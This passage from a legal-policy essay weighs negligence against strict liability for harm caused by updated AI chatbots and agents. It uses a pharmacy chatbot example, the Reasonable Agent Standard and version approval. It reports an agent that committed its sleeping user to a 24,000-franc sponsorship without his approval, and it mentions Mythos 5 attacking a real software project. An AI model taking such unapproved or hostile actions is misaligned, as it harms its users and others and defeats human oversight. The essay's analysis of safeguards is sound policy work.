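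Choi argues that ordinary software developers meet these conditions but is less sure about people who build AI models, because AI had not yet become essential and experts seemed more likely to agree on how to build it. Choi therefore favors strict liability at first. Later, courts could require reasonable care where experts agree on basic practices and defer to professional custom where they don't.

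The claim that AI isn't essential has weakened since 2024, as more people and businesses now depend on it. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't belong to a licensed profession that regulates itself, which gives courts less reason to defer to them. Deferring to them would also be risky while industry customs are still forming. If most companies released small updates without regression tests, a customary-care standard could excuse them all, but a court following *The T.J. Hooper* could still find them negligent.

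### Would skipping a regression test be negligent?

Suppose the pharmacy chain has installed its filter, which leaves five injuries a year, each costing $50,000 on average. One monthly update in ten makes the chatbot's dangerous answers five times as common, and without a test the chain takes three months to notice. A bad update therefore causes about five extra injuries, which cost $250,000.

The chain could ask the old and new versions the same 280 questions about risky drug combinations. If the share of dangerous answers rose from 1% to 5%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. A pharmacist would need about 19 hours to read all 560 answers at two minutes each. With an engineer's time and the cost of running the models, the test might cost $5,000. Hand's formula compares that with the harm it would prevent:

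*Expected harm prevented per update = 10% × 80% × $250,000 = $20,000*

Under the formula, skipping a $5,000 test that prevents $20,000 of harm is negligent. The test would still be worth its cost if only one update in 30 were bad, but not if fewer than one in 40 were.

A clinic with one hundredth as many customers would prevent only $200 of harm per update, so the formula wouldn't require it to spend $5,000 on the test. But a company that supplied the same chatbot to 1,000 such clinics could run the test once and prevent $200,000 of harm. The duty to test should fall mainly on whoever can test for many users at once. A small deployer could reasonably ask for the results before accepting the update.

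Skipping the test wouldn't automatically make the chain liable. The woman who took ibuprofen would also have to show that a test would probably have caught the mistake and that the chain would have acted on it. An 80% chance of detection would be enough if the update had made bad advice about drug combinations more common in general. If the update had affected only one rare pair, she would have to show that a sensible test would have included that pair.

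A company could also technically comply with a testing rule by choosing questions it expected the new version to pass. Fear of lawsuits might discourage honest testing, because a test that finds a fault creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious problem for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Legislatures could respond by allowing extra damages against developers who don't investigate and disclose harm, or who don't hire independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would fully solve the problem and concludes that regulators or independent experts must also check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

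### Required design features

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

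*Acting with AI* uses this case to explain its Reasonable Agent Standard, which would require AI agents to have certain safety features. It has four parts, which the proposal calls architectural commitments:

- **Constraint verification gates** make the agent describe a high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, involve significant money, have legal consequences or affect other people.
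- **Epistemic transparency** means showing users where information came from and how uncertain it is, so that a lawyer can tell a real court decision from text the model has generated.
- **Runtime grounding** means checking during a long task that the agent is still doing what the user wanted. The developer could limit the number of tool calls, for example, or make the agent ask for its permissions again.
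- **Forensic logging** keeps tamper-evident records of the user's prompts, the agent's actions and any approvals.

A gate would have shown Heyneman the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it. Some coding agents already ask before running commands or editing files, but mainly to prevent technical damage. The proposed standard would extend these checks to financial and legal commitments. Users could give an agent more freedom, which might reduce what they could recover if something went wrong. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover making up damaging claims about a stranger.

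These requirements could stay the same through any number of updates, and a court could check compliance by examining the code, screens and logs. *Operational Agency* similarly treats an AI's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. *Acting with AI* would let courts treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design and could shift the burden of proof to the company. That is tougher on companies than the federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

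Having a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works, though. Suppose the model decides which payments are risky enough to need approval. The March version flags 98% of large payments for approval, and the April version flags only 80%, so ten times as many now go through without approval. A separate program that held every payment above $500 for approval would be safer, because an update to the model couldn't weaken it. Where the model decides which payments need approval, the company should test those decisions again after each update.

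People may also stop reading the warnings. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that users could get used to approving requests, that uncertainty labels could overwhelm them, and that nobody has tested whether its safeguards reduce harm. A developer could therefore meet the standard with an agent that asks for permission 100 times a day, even if its user starts approving everything without looking.

The standard is also better suited to agents than to ordinary chatbots. When the pharmacy's chatbot recommends ibuprofen, the customer has no action to approve. Adding "this answer may be wrong" wouldn't help much if the same warning appeared under every answer. A court would still have to consider the advice itself or how carefully the company had tested the chatbot.

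### Approval for one version

A regulator or independent assessor could approve one version of a model with a particular system prompt, settings and tools, and require the company to test it again after any material change. The company and the court would then know exactly what the approval covered.

The AI policy group Fathom makes a good case for setting standards before anyone is hurt. It points out that jurors may have to decide whether a company chose reasonable safety measures many years earlier, when the field was new. By then, AI will have changed so much that the verdict probably won't tell companies what reasonable care requires. Fathom wants experts to keep the standards up to date and give companies clear ways to meet them. It also promotes independent organizations that would verify AI safety, so it has a stake in who those experts are.

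The hardest question is who decides which changes count as "material". The developer knows the most about a change but saves money by calling it minor. A regulator could set a fixed threshold, but simple measures can leave out important changes. The EU's computing-power rule, for example, would not cover the clinic contractor's fine-tuning, and a rule based on changes to the weights would not cover the contractor's decision to turn off reasoning.

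It would be better to define a material change by its effect, as one that alters safety-related behavior by more than an unchanged system normally varies. A company would then have to test every change to find out which ones need a full assessment, but a short screening test would make this manageable. The pharmacy chain could ask its 280 questions after every change and order a full assessment if the results got noticeably worse. As under an FDA change plan, it should compare each version with the one originally approved.

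Some changes, such as replacing the underlying model or letting a chatbot spend money, should require a full assessment whatever the screening test shows. An outside assessor should set the threshold for all other changes, and the company should keep a record of each change it treats as minor. If someone is later hurt, a court could use these records to check whether the company split one large change into several small ones.

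Legislatures would also have to decide how much protection approval gives in court. Hurwitz and Lu describe some state laws that presume a product is not defective if it meets certain government safety standards, though the injured person can still prove otherwise. A Michigan law that the state's supreme court upheld in 2003 went further and, with some exceptions, shielded the makers of FDA-approved drugs completely. Complete protection would be dangerous for AI, because approval tests can't rule out rare failures. A rebuttable presumption is more reasonable, provided it ends as soon as the company makes a material change.

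The United States is moving toward outside audits, but not toward approval of individual versions. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

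These commitments are voluntary, and an audit that found good controls in January would be only weak evidence that a model released in March was safe. Still, a plaintiff injured later in 2027 could use the standards as evidence of what careful developers do, especially against a company that had promised to follow them. They would be much less useful for showing what a developer should have known in 2025.

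### When careful testing isn't enough

If courts judge only how carefully a company prepares its updates, the victim of a carefully tested but harmful update may recover nothing. In the pharmacy example, the chain has installed the filter and tests every update. Five people a year are still injured by errors the filter misses, and roughly one more because the test misses about one bad update in five. The chain could have pharmacists reread every answer, but that would cost far more than the harm it prevented. Under Hand's formula, the chain would therefore not be negligent, even though about six people a year would be injured.

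Under strict liability, the chain would pay for all six, or about $310,000 a year. A victim would have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the injury, but not what the chain had tested or what its rivals were doing. The chain would still have good reason to use the filter and the regression test, since each costs less than the harm it prevents. Updates would cause much less legal difficulty because nobody would need to decide how careful the chain had been with a particular version.

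This applies only to a rule that makes the company pay for any harm its system causes. Strict product liability usually requires a defect, so courts still need some benchmark for the product, but the manufacturer's careful procedures matter less. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a manufacturer could not defend its design by showing that it complied with industry standards, because such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. By the same reasoning, jurors in a strict liability case might never hear about the chain's regression tests.

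Ramakrishnan objects to general strict liability mainly because it would discourage useful products whose benefits go mostly to other people. Suppose the chatbot earns the chain $200,000 a year and saves customers $1 million in time and doctors' fees. Paying $310,000 in damages would turn the chain's profit into a loss, so it might close the service even though the benefits far outweighed the injuries. The chain could avoid the loss by charging customers about six cents more per conversation. The objection is therefore stronger for products whose makers can't easily charge for the benefits, such as models that anyone can download for free.

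A broad rule would also make developers pay for harm that is hard to blame on them. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the money. In another, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. Few people would want the original developer to pay in either case. Lawmakers could exclude such cases, but they would then have to decide which harms count as the model's own failures.

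Strict liability may also work badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company can release a model in a way that creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the company is worth less than $1 trillion, either disaster would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might protect the company from liability altogether.

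To help victims without adopting strict liability, Ramakrishnan would let a clear malfunction count as evidence of the developer's carelessness. The victim could then take the case to a jury without other proof of carelessness. A malfunction might be something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, or behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

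This approach suits systems that change often, because the victim can start with what the model did, and the company then has to explain how it tested that version. The woman who took ibuprofen could probably get her case to a jury with her saved conversation, her medical records and her own testimony. But the chain could defend itself by pointing to its filter, its regression tests and the cost of doing more. If the jury decided the chain had been careful, she would have to pay her own hospital bill.
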